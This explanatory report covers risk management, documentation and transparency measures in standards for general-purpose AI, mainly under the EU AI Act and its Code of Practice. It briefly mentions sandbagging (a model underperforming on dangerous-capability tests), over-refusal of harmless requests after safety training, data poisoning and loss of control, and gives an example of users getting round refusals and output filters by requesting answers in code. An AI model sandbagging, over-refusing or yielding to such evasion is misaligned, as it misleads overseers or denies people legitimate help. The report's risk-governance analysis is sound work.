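# Risk management, documentation and transparency measures in standards for general-purpose AI

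## What standards for general-purpose AI are, and who writes them

Standards for general-purpose AI are documents in which experts agree on what developers of broadly capable AI models should do to keep the models' risks acceptable, and what they should record and disclose about the models. The measures include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them against theft, reporting accidents and publishing an account of the models' limits. Standards bodies have finished few of these documents. The European Union (EU) has had enforceable rules for such models since 2 August 2026 but has no standard to accompany them, so a voluntary code of practice is used for now.

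### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The term comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely synonymous with "foundation model", the term common among researchers. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which in EU law means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A model is classed this way if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it.

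Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. A health firm buys access, adds its own instructions, a library of medical guidelines and a chat window, and sells the result to clinics as a medical chatbot. The first company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and put it on the market under its own name. The chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a product or service that contains at least one general-purpose AI model. The health firm is a downstream provider, a company that builds its own system on someone else's model. If the first company also offers the public its own chat app, it is the provider of both a model and a system.

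Each party's legal duties depend on the division between the model and the system built on it, which Nannini and colleagues describe as separate objects of regulation. Chapter V of the AI Act governs the model. Chapter III governs the system if it is "high-risk", a class for uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. A chatbot that helps to diagnose patients can also be high-risk, and a clinic that uses it then has its own duties.

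The health firm does not know what data went into the model, and the developer does not know what patients will ask, though both affect safety. A standard for models therefore has to cover both what the developer can control and what the health firm needs to learn from the developer.

### Standard, harmonised standard, code and law

A standard is a document in which the members of a recognised body agree on requirements or guidance for common use. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a hypothetical standard stated that a provider shall keep a log of incidents and should review it every month, a company that reviewed its log every two months could still claim to follow the standard, but a company with no log could not.

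Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a newsletter on standards for workplace safety, warned that judges in a dispute could decide that a company knew the content of a standard and had to follow it. They advised drafting committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and otherwise to consider leaving the matter out.

Four kinds of document come up in this field, and they differ mainly in their legal force.

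| Document | Who writes it | Must a provider follow it? | What a provider gains in the EU by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the AI Act | The EU's legislators | Yes | Lawful access to the market |
| Standard | Experts in a standards body | No, unless a law or contract demands it | Evidence of good practice |
| Harmonised standard | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | No | A presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited the standard |
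| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, in a process run by the Commission's AI Office | No, providers choose whether to sign | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |

A harmonised standard is valuable because it gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. The European Commission requests a standard in support of a particular law, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once the reference is published, and not before, authorities presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the burden is then on the authorities to disprove conformity. Providers must still comply with the law, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, but they no longer have to defend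 a method of their own in detail.

### The bodies that write them

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of a joint technical committee on information technology. Two worldwide standards bodies run the joint committee, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42's standards include ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

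Europe's counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. According to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. National delegations prepare the drafts. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping. National bodies then comment on the draft in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote.

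The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows European committees to adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers to build on international work where it can. But it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard instead, which became EN 18286.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, tries to speed up the early stage of standards development. It gathers public comments and writes "zero drafts", which it offers to standards bodies as starting points. One draft covers how to document models and datasets.

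Outsiders find it hard to see who shapes a European draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness. The Commission had earlier told the complainant that members of JTC 21 share minutes and lists of participants among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevent wider release of the minutes. The Ombudsman then wrote to the Commission that this raises questions about who takes part and which interests are involved. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. But broad participation does not show the public who argued for which clause,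 and a clause in a cited standard can determine what a company has to do to comply.

### Why Europe has no standard for models

The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) extends the presumption of conformity to these models as well as to high-risk systems. It also requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay" and, "as applicable", standards for the duties of model providers.

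The Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data governance, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Several of these would matter for a general-purpose model too, but following a standard written for high-risk systems, such as the medical chatbot, would not lead to a presumption that the underlying model's developer has met its own duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is waiting because it wants to test the Code of Practice first.

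Bisconti and Galisai favour standards for AI, despite a technical case for waiting. A standard presupposes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and they list several ways in which AI falls short of that. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, small changes in test data can cause large drops in measured performance, and developers update their models often. A single pass mark would also not suit all uses, since a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool. But without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors have to compare evidence that has little in common. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards set methods, duties and forms of evidence, and that separate standards for each sector set the thresholds. On that view,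 the immaturity of AI testing is more a reason to begin with process and documentation than to put off a request for standards altogether.

The high-risk request shows how long the work can take. The Commission made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. That October they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but in late October 2026 all but one were still in development.

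The exception is EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonised standard at the end of that month. It gained legal effect later, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission did so on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. European Parliament Research also dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October. The standard supports the duties of high-risk system providers, so it does not fill the gap for general-purpose models.

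Similar delays affect standards outside AI. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for setting a European standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback when standards are not ready. Even at the faster pace, standards for AI models requested in early 2027 would not be ready until around 2031.

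### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter, which contains most of the detailed risk management measures, is meant only for the few providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act.

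Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

Signing the Code has practical advantages, because the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission describes the Code as similar in purpose to harmonised standards, but the Code carries no presumption of conformity. Under Article 53 of the Act, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

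The Code is also easier to change than a standard, and easier to leave. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review it at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. A company that withdrew would still be bound by the Act, but it would no longer be committed to the Code's measures, many of which are far more specific than the law.

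Signatories and the AI Office settle how to apply the Code through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce aims to have the Code applied coherently, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*. Companies that follow the Code therefore take part in deciding how to apply it, which helps with unclear passages but gives outsiders another reason to ask for published records.

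### Enforcement ahead of the standards

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used its new powers to demand information from leading developers on security, safety and copyright.

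The rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, have been postponed. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to set later dates, partly because the standards were missing. Most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now come under the rules on 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. In the medical chatbot example, the company that trained the model already answers to the AI Office, with the Code as its main guide. If the chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device, the health firm has until August 2028 to comply, and it can already follow one cited standard.

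## What counts as a risk management measure, and which ones are proposed

Writers of standards for general-purpose AI models need a list of measures to choose from and a rule for what belongs on it. The AI Standards Lab, a group of researchers who prepare material for standards writers, offers both in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). The paper catalogues things that can go wrong with such models and steps that developers can take in response.

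### Four definitions

The catalogue uses four terms, which Gipiškis and colleagues took largely from the AI Act and from international standards:

- **Risk** is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm.
- **Harm** is a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment.
- A **risk source** is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or together with other things.
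- A **risk management measure** is a step designed to lower risk, alone or together with other steps. It can identify, prevent or reduce a risk or its source.

Suppose the model behind a medical chatbot states its right and wrong answers with equal confidence. This misplaced confidence is a risk source. A patient who takes a wrong dose because of a confident answer suffers harm, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe that harm is. Adding a confidence score that matches how often the model is right would be a risk management measure.

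The definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Many people multiply them, which makes a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people equal to a 10% chance of injuring 100 people, at ten expected injuries each. A measure can lower either factor. The confidence score makes a wrong dose less likely, and releasing a new version to a few clinics first limits how many patients a fault can affect.

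Other documents use different words for the same things. Some international standards call a risk source a "hazard", and the "risks" listed in the AI Risk Repository, a public database, are closer to the catalogue's risk sources. Counting the risks in two documents is therefore a poor way to compare their coverage.

### Measures from data to security

Some measures apply before training begins. A developer can record how it collected, labelled and maintained a dataset, and warn of ways others might unintentionally misuse the data. It can also clean the data in layers. A simple program might first look for duplicate or badly formatted files, and a statistical method might then flag for closer inspection the examples that most influence the trained model. Cleaning helps against poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach the model a harmful behaviour. But filtering very large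 collections of web pages is either very difficult or removes a lot of usable data.

During training, a developer can cut the model off from the internet, or let it read web pages but not submit forms or post anything. This stops a half-trained model from publishing harmful material or overloading other people's websites. In adversarial training, the developer generates inputs meant to fool the model and trains it to respond to them correctly.

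Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can undo some of this work. If the health firm fine-tuned its chatbot's model on harmless clinical text, the model could become more likely to give harmful answers. One countermeasure is to train the model so that its safeguards survive later changes to its weights, the numbers it learns in training. This matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can modify them.

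The catalogue's evaluation measures include benchmarks and red teaming. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, take little effort to rerun, but their questions are usually public, so they cannot include sensitive material about, say, biological weapons. Red teaming, in which people simulate attacks on the model, can reveal more but takes more effort. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, in which a developer runs benchmarks often and calls in a red team when the scores suggest a problem. This method depends on benchmark scores correlating with red-team results.

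Other entries are meant to keep tests reliable. Benchmark creators can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Otherwise, a model may score well because it has seen the answers. Red teams can ask for the final version of a model, since late fine-tuning may introduce new weaknesses. Providers can also submit a model before release to auditors they did not choose, which makes it harder to pick a lenient one.

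The catalogue also has chapters on deployment and cybersecurity. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 measures for a survey of experts, including typical ones in these areas. A developer can release a powerful model in stages, check the identity of customers who want access to it, filter dangerous requests and answers, or limit the model's use of outside tools. It can pay people who report vulnerabilities and rehearse its response to an emergency. It can also protect unreleased model weights from theft by strengthening its computer security and guarding against insiders.

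Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue is incomplete. They also left out most of the measures that four ISO/IEC standards already cover, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. A company that used only the catalogue would therefore miss much of the ordinary management and security work in those standards.

### A catalogue made for copying

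Gipiškis and colleagues placed the catalogue's entries in the public domain, so a committee can copy them word for word or change them, without attribution. The group also avoided taking wording from copyrighted sources. This is useful in European standards work because experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, and text that belonged to someone else could cause problems later.

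The entries describe measures without specifying whether or when a developer should use them. The entry on web access, for example, states that developers "can" restrict it during training. To make this a requirement, a committee would have to change "can" to "shall", decide which models the rule applies to and specify what evidence would satisfy an assessor. Because the descriptions are separate from any recommendation, people who disagree about regulation can still agree on what a measure is. But the catalogue does not help a committee decide whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Gipiškis and colleagues leave readers to judge which risks matter most.

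Some measures in the catalogue carry the label "experimental", which means that they often have an effect in published studies but researchers do not yet know their drawbacks well, or that their inventors still regard them as research. Safeguards that survive later fine-tuning have this label. So does debate, in which two AI models argue over an answer too complicated for a person to check unaided, and a human or AI judge picks the more convincing side. The labels date from 2024, so a committee using the catalogue now would need to recheck each one.

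### Hard cases for the definition

A measure has to be "designed to" lower risk, so a filter built for that purpose is still a measure even if it stops no attacks. Whether some entries in the catalogue count as measures therefore depends on the developer's motives. The catalogue lists synthetic data, meaning artificially generated examples, as a measure because it can balance a biased dataset or mask private records. A developer that used synthetic data only to make its model better at mathematics would not be managing risk.

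The definition also covers identifying risks, so it includes techniques for analysing risk, such as risk matrices. It includes tests that don't change the model, such as benchmarks, which make a model safer only if someone acts on the scores.

A measure can also be a risk source. A robustness certificate is a proof that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. For a picture, the certificate gives a radius *r* and guarantees the same answer for every altered version whose distance from the original is at most *r*. This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. An attacker who learns *r* can skip the smaller changes, which are bound to fail, and search just outside the certified region. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore list certificates as an experimental measure and, in the next entry, list their exploitation by attackers as a risk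 source.

The two labels are compatible because one describes a step's purpose and the other its possible effects. Other measures in the catalogue also have drawbacks.

| Measure | Risk that can come with it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's resistance to new attacks gets worse as training continues |
| Safety training | The model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
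| Using an AI model to grade AI outputs | The grader prefers longer answers, or its own |
| Studying a model's internal workings | An attacker finds the parts that keep the model safe and weakens them |
| Outside audit | Auditors without the skills or capacity for rigorous tests give a model a pass it has not earned |

Gipiškis and colleagues cite a statistical analysis in which scores on safety benchmarks rose substantially with models' general performance. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and report the higher safety score as a safety improvement. If a standard only required companies to list their measures, the lists would provide little information about risk. The standard would also need to require companies to report what each measure achieved and what new problems it caused.

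### The Berkeley profile

The University of California, Berkeley has published guidance on what developers should do, mainly for those building the largest and most advanced models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a profile, which means it adapts general frameworks to a particular field. It draws on ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which are both voluntary and apply to all kinds of AI.

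The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions, and the profile does the same. The profile names nine high-priority steps, which Barrett and colleagues regard as the minimum for anyone who uses it.

| Function | What it covers | High-priority steps |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Take responsibility for the tasks your organisation is well placed to do; include risk factors in reports to users, regulators and others |
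| Map | Identifying risks in context | Set limits on tolerable risk; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; identify whether the model could have severe or catastrophic effects |
| Measure | Assessing how trustworthy the AI is | Use red teams and adversarial testing; keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage | Deciding how to respond to risks | Check all these steps before each major decision to go ahead; apply controls such as independent audits and staged release |

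The responsibility rule helps divide work between companies. An organisation should take on a task if it has the information and ability to act on it, or much more of either than others in the supply chain. In the medical example, the model's developer would test whether the model can help someone make a weapon, because it can examine the model directly. The health firm would test whether the chatbot misleads patients, because it knows the guidelines and the clinics.

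Developers should also record which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did. An assessor could then ask, for instance, why a company rejected staged release, instead of only checking whether it has a release policy. But the profile tells developers to apply controls "as appropriate", which leaves much to their judgement.

Barrett and colleagues retrospectively applied a draft of version 1.1 of the guidance to real foundation models and published the results in a separate document. Such a trial can show whether the guidance makes sense for existing models, but not whether following it reduces harm, because no developer in the trial had to make decisions under the guidance. Showing that would require comparing, over time, companies that use the profile with companies that do not.

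Version 1.1 of the profile covers newer concerns such as sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test of dangerous abilities than it could, but leaves fuller treatment of AI agents to later versions. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue already has a chapter on agents, so a committee that wanted to cover them could take descriptions from it and turn them into duties as the profile does.

### How experts rank the measures

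A committee has to decide which of the many proposed measures to put first. Uuk and colleagues put this question to experts. They reviewed the literature and ran a trial survey in which 15 people rated 37 measures, then cut the list to 27. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 (25%) responded.

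The respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats from weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues used both answers to pick out eight priority measures. The ranges below show the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risk areas.

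| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Governance structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
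| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that stop development or deployment when a model crosses them | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts surveyed included third-party audits in their combination of ten measures, making audits the most popular choice. They agreed less about advanced information security and about banning high-stakes uses. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

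Only one of the eight measures, filtering, is a technical barrier that operates while people use a model. The other seven concern what a company finds out, whom it tells and who can stop it. A standard that included only technical controls would leave out most of the measures these experts value.

The order of the top measures is less certain than it looks in the table. With 76 answers, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way even in a random sample. This sample was not random, because Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite through publications, recommendations and professional networks. All respondents rated all four areas, so specialists in one area, such as nuclear risk, also gave opinions on others, such as elections.

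Based on the published percentages, about 6 of the 52 industry experts invited took part in the survey (12%), compared with about 30 of the 103 from non-profit organisations (29%). People who build and run models may know of practical obstacles that the others do not, but they may also have reasons to dislike outside scrutiny. The survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The survey's instructions are a bigger limitation. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Their answers therefore describe how well a measure would work under good conditions, and it is often doubtful that those conditions would hold. Several experts commented that a risk assessment is only as good as the independence of whoever does it, and some also pointed out that auditors have no standard methods.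 The ranking is useful for deciding what to study or specify first, but it records opinions and is not evidence that any of the measures has prevented harm.

### What "state of the art" means

Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the state of the art. The European Commission's request for AI standards, quoted by Gipiškis and colleagues, defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". Under this definition, the state of the art need not include the latest research if it is still experimental.

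By this test, a measure needs both evidence and acceptance, so neither a promising laboratory result nor a common company practice without supporting findings is enough. Caution is justified because if a standard required an experimental measure that later proved harmful, every company that followed the standard would have the same fault, and changing the text could take years. In its review of AI standards, the Commission also looks for clear requirements and reproducible tests, which experimental methods often cannot offer.

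The objection is that few practices are settled for the most advanced models. If standards include only accepted practice, they may give the least guidance on the models that worry people most. Gipiškis and colleagues partly address this by separating knowledge of a danger from knowledge of a remedy. In their view, all the risk sources in their catalogue belong to the state of the art, but some of the measures do not. A developer could then not claim to be unaware that people can cheaply retrain a model with published weights for harmful purposes. Because the safeguards against such retraining are still experimental, the developer would have to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

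Because a model's outputs vary, Bisconti and Galisai would have a second laboratory check whether the properties that matter for safety stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, rather than reproduce the outputs exactly. They would also require laboratories to report how much their results vary. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, a standard could require staged release with close monitoring.

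This seems the most workable answer, since a standard can require a company to deal openly with uncertainty before researchers have resolved it. But someone still has to decide how much variation is too much, and whose acceptance the word "accepted" refers to. In practice, the people who draft the standard decide much of this.

### Who decides what is accepted

Critics of European AI standards argue that too many of the people who write them come from large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, found that 78 of the 143 members (55%) of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, represented companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The committee is working on standards for high-risk systems, but it would be an obvious candidate to write a future standard for general-purpose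 models.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the European Commission cited a questionnaire begun within JTC 21 in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, while consultants answering the questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's online list of members does not give their employers and the Commission holds no official figures.

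The Commission also defended the role of industry. Drafting a technical standard takes technical knowledge, and companies are its main users. Other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The EU also pays consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations to take part in standardisation in general, with average annual grants of €366,000 to €1.65 million each. Even so, these organisations report that the length and cost of the process make it hard to contribute to international standards.

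The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content that standards bodies produce. It later told the Ombudsman that it has a duty to monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and advisers in JTC 21. It has also chosen to rely on its own staff for the final review of AI standards, although it can call on outside consultants.

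This division of labour is harder to defend when a standard affects fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. Engineers can agree on how to measure a difference in error rates between two groups, but deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political question. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute paper published before the AI Act became law, warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. The Commission has acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law may look like a new challenge.

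Corporate Europe Observatory wants the public to know who the experts work for, which clients the consultants represent and what is in the minutes. It relies partly on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and found an overriding public interest in access to them in 2024. The European Commission replied that drafts and minutes are different because only a cited standard has legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But the committee has already made many of its choices by then.

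European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her inquiry ended on 25 November, two days before her office announced its call for more openness. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their work. Her call therefore consists of suggestions and does not oblige the committee to publish its minutes.

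Pressure for speed makes the question more urgent. When CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025 and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). A smaller group may well finish sooner, but if a test of good practice depends on acceptance, there is less reason to think that a text debated by fewer people passes it.

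The Commission's proposal of October 2026 to speed up standard-setting would also permit wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system under defined conditions, and allow other standards organisations to contribute, The Brussels Times reports. Companies could use interim results to support a claim of conformity. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). SMEUnited, an association of small businesses, objected in a statement that it risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). For general-purpose AI, such changes could bring newer measures into use years earlier. They would also make it necessary to ask who wrote the outside specifications and whether those writers publish the minutes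 of their meetings.

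## How risks are analysed and when they are accepted

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the first four commitments, a provider writes a policy, identifies and analyses risks, and then decides whether to proceed or stop. The Code prescribes these steps, but each provider decides how much risk it will accept.

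### The written framework

Under Commitment 1, a provider that has signed the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its models. The policy sets out the levels of risk the provider has defined, the safeguards it would need at each level, and who is responsible for what. It also states whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead.

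The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the company's risks are no longer acceptable. Each review covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company must explain in a changelog how and why each version differs from the last.

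The changelog is useful because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weaker commitment is a sensible correction or a retreat if the company does not give its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification.

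Signatories assess their models at two levels. They run light tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation or wider user access. They assess a model fully at least before it goes on the market. If the light tests or an incident suggest a problem, they must examine the model in more depth.

### Finding and estimating the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. Each signatory also lists other possible risks, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and determines which are systemic. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that discrimination is not among the four. Whether a signatory examines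 it as a systemic risk therefore depends on the signatory's own analysis.

Many companies seem poorly prepared to look for risks beyond a fixed list. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the 12 frameworks close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

The company writes scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm. Under Commitment 3, it then gathers outside information, tests the model, models how it could cause the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It keeps monitoring the model after release. At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

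The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range in percentages and euros. A company can therefore meet the requirement without giving any numbers. Leaving them out is understandable where data are scarce, but then nobody can later check whether a rating of "unlikely" was right.

### Techniques from other industries

The AI Standards Lab's catalogue describes several methods of risk analysis that are well established in other fields. AI developers have so far made only limited use of some of them.

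| Technique | How it works | What it could do for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Analysts vary a few driving forces, such as who owns the most capable models, and write out the futures that result | Suggest risks that nobody has seen yet |
| Delphi technique | Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, until they agree or stop changing their minds | Estimate likelihood where data are missing |
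| Bow-tie analysis | Analysts draw one unwanted event with its causes on the left and its effects on the right, and place safeguards on both sides | Show where safeguards are thin |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for control actions that could lead to a loss | Find failures that come from interactions |
| Risk matrix | Analysts rate likelihood and severity, and multiply the ratings | Sort risks by priority |

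According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the Delphi technique may produce more accurate likelihood estimates than averaging separate guesses or holding a simple group discussion. It can also be part of a cross-impact analysis, in which experts split a question such as "how fast will AI advance?" into linked events, such as better chips and better algorithms, and estimate the likelihood of each given the others. But experts who have all read the same few papers can agree on a wrong estimate.

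### A bow-tie for weapons information

Gipiškis and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram for a model that gives someone information on making a biological weapon. The causes, on the left, include dangerous material in the training data and too little fine-tuning for safety. The developer can respond by filtering the data and having a red team attack the model before release. The effects, on the right, are that someone makes the weapon and uses it. The safeguards against these are checking customers' identities and censoring the model's output.

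Which side a safeguard belongs on depends on how the event is worded. An output filter belongs on the right if the event is "the model generates the instructions", because the filter acts after that, but on the left if the event is "a user receives the instructions". In the second case, the developer controls very little on the right. A company that drew its filter on both sides would count one safeguard as two.

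Another limit of the method is that one technique may defeat both safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask the model for such instructions 1,000 times, the model refuses 95% of the requests, and the filter catches 90% of the remaining answers. Fifty requests get past the refusals, and five answers get past the filter. But if people get round the refusals by asking for the answer in code, the filter may not recognise the answer either, and all fifty could get through.

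System-theoretic process analysis is better suited to such interactions. In the medical chatbot example, the loss might be a patient taking a wrong dose. One unsafe control action would be the developer updating the model without telling the health firm. Another would be the firm replacing its library of guidelines without repeating its tests. Every part of the chatbot might work as designed in both cases, so an analyst looking for broken parts could miss the danger.

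### What a risk matrix can hide

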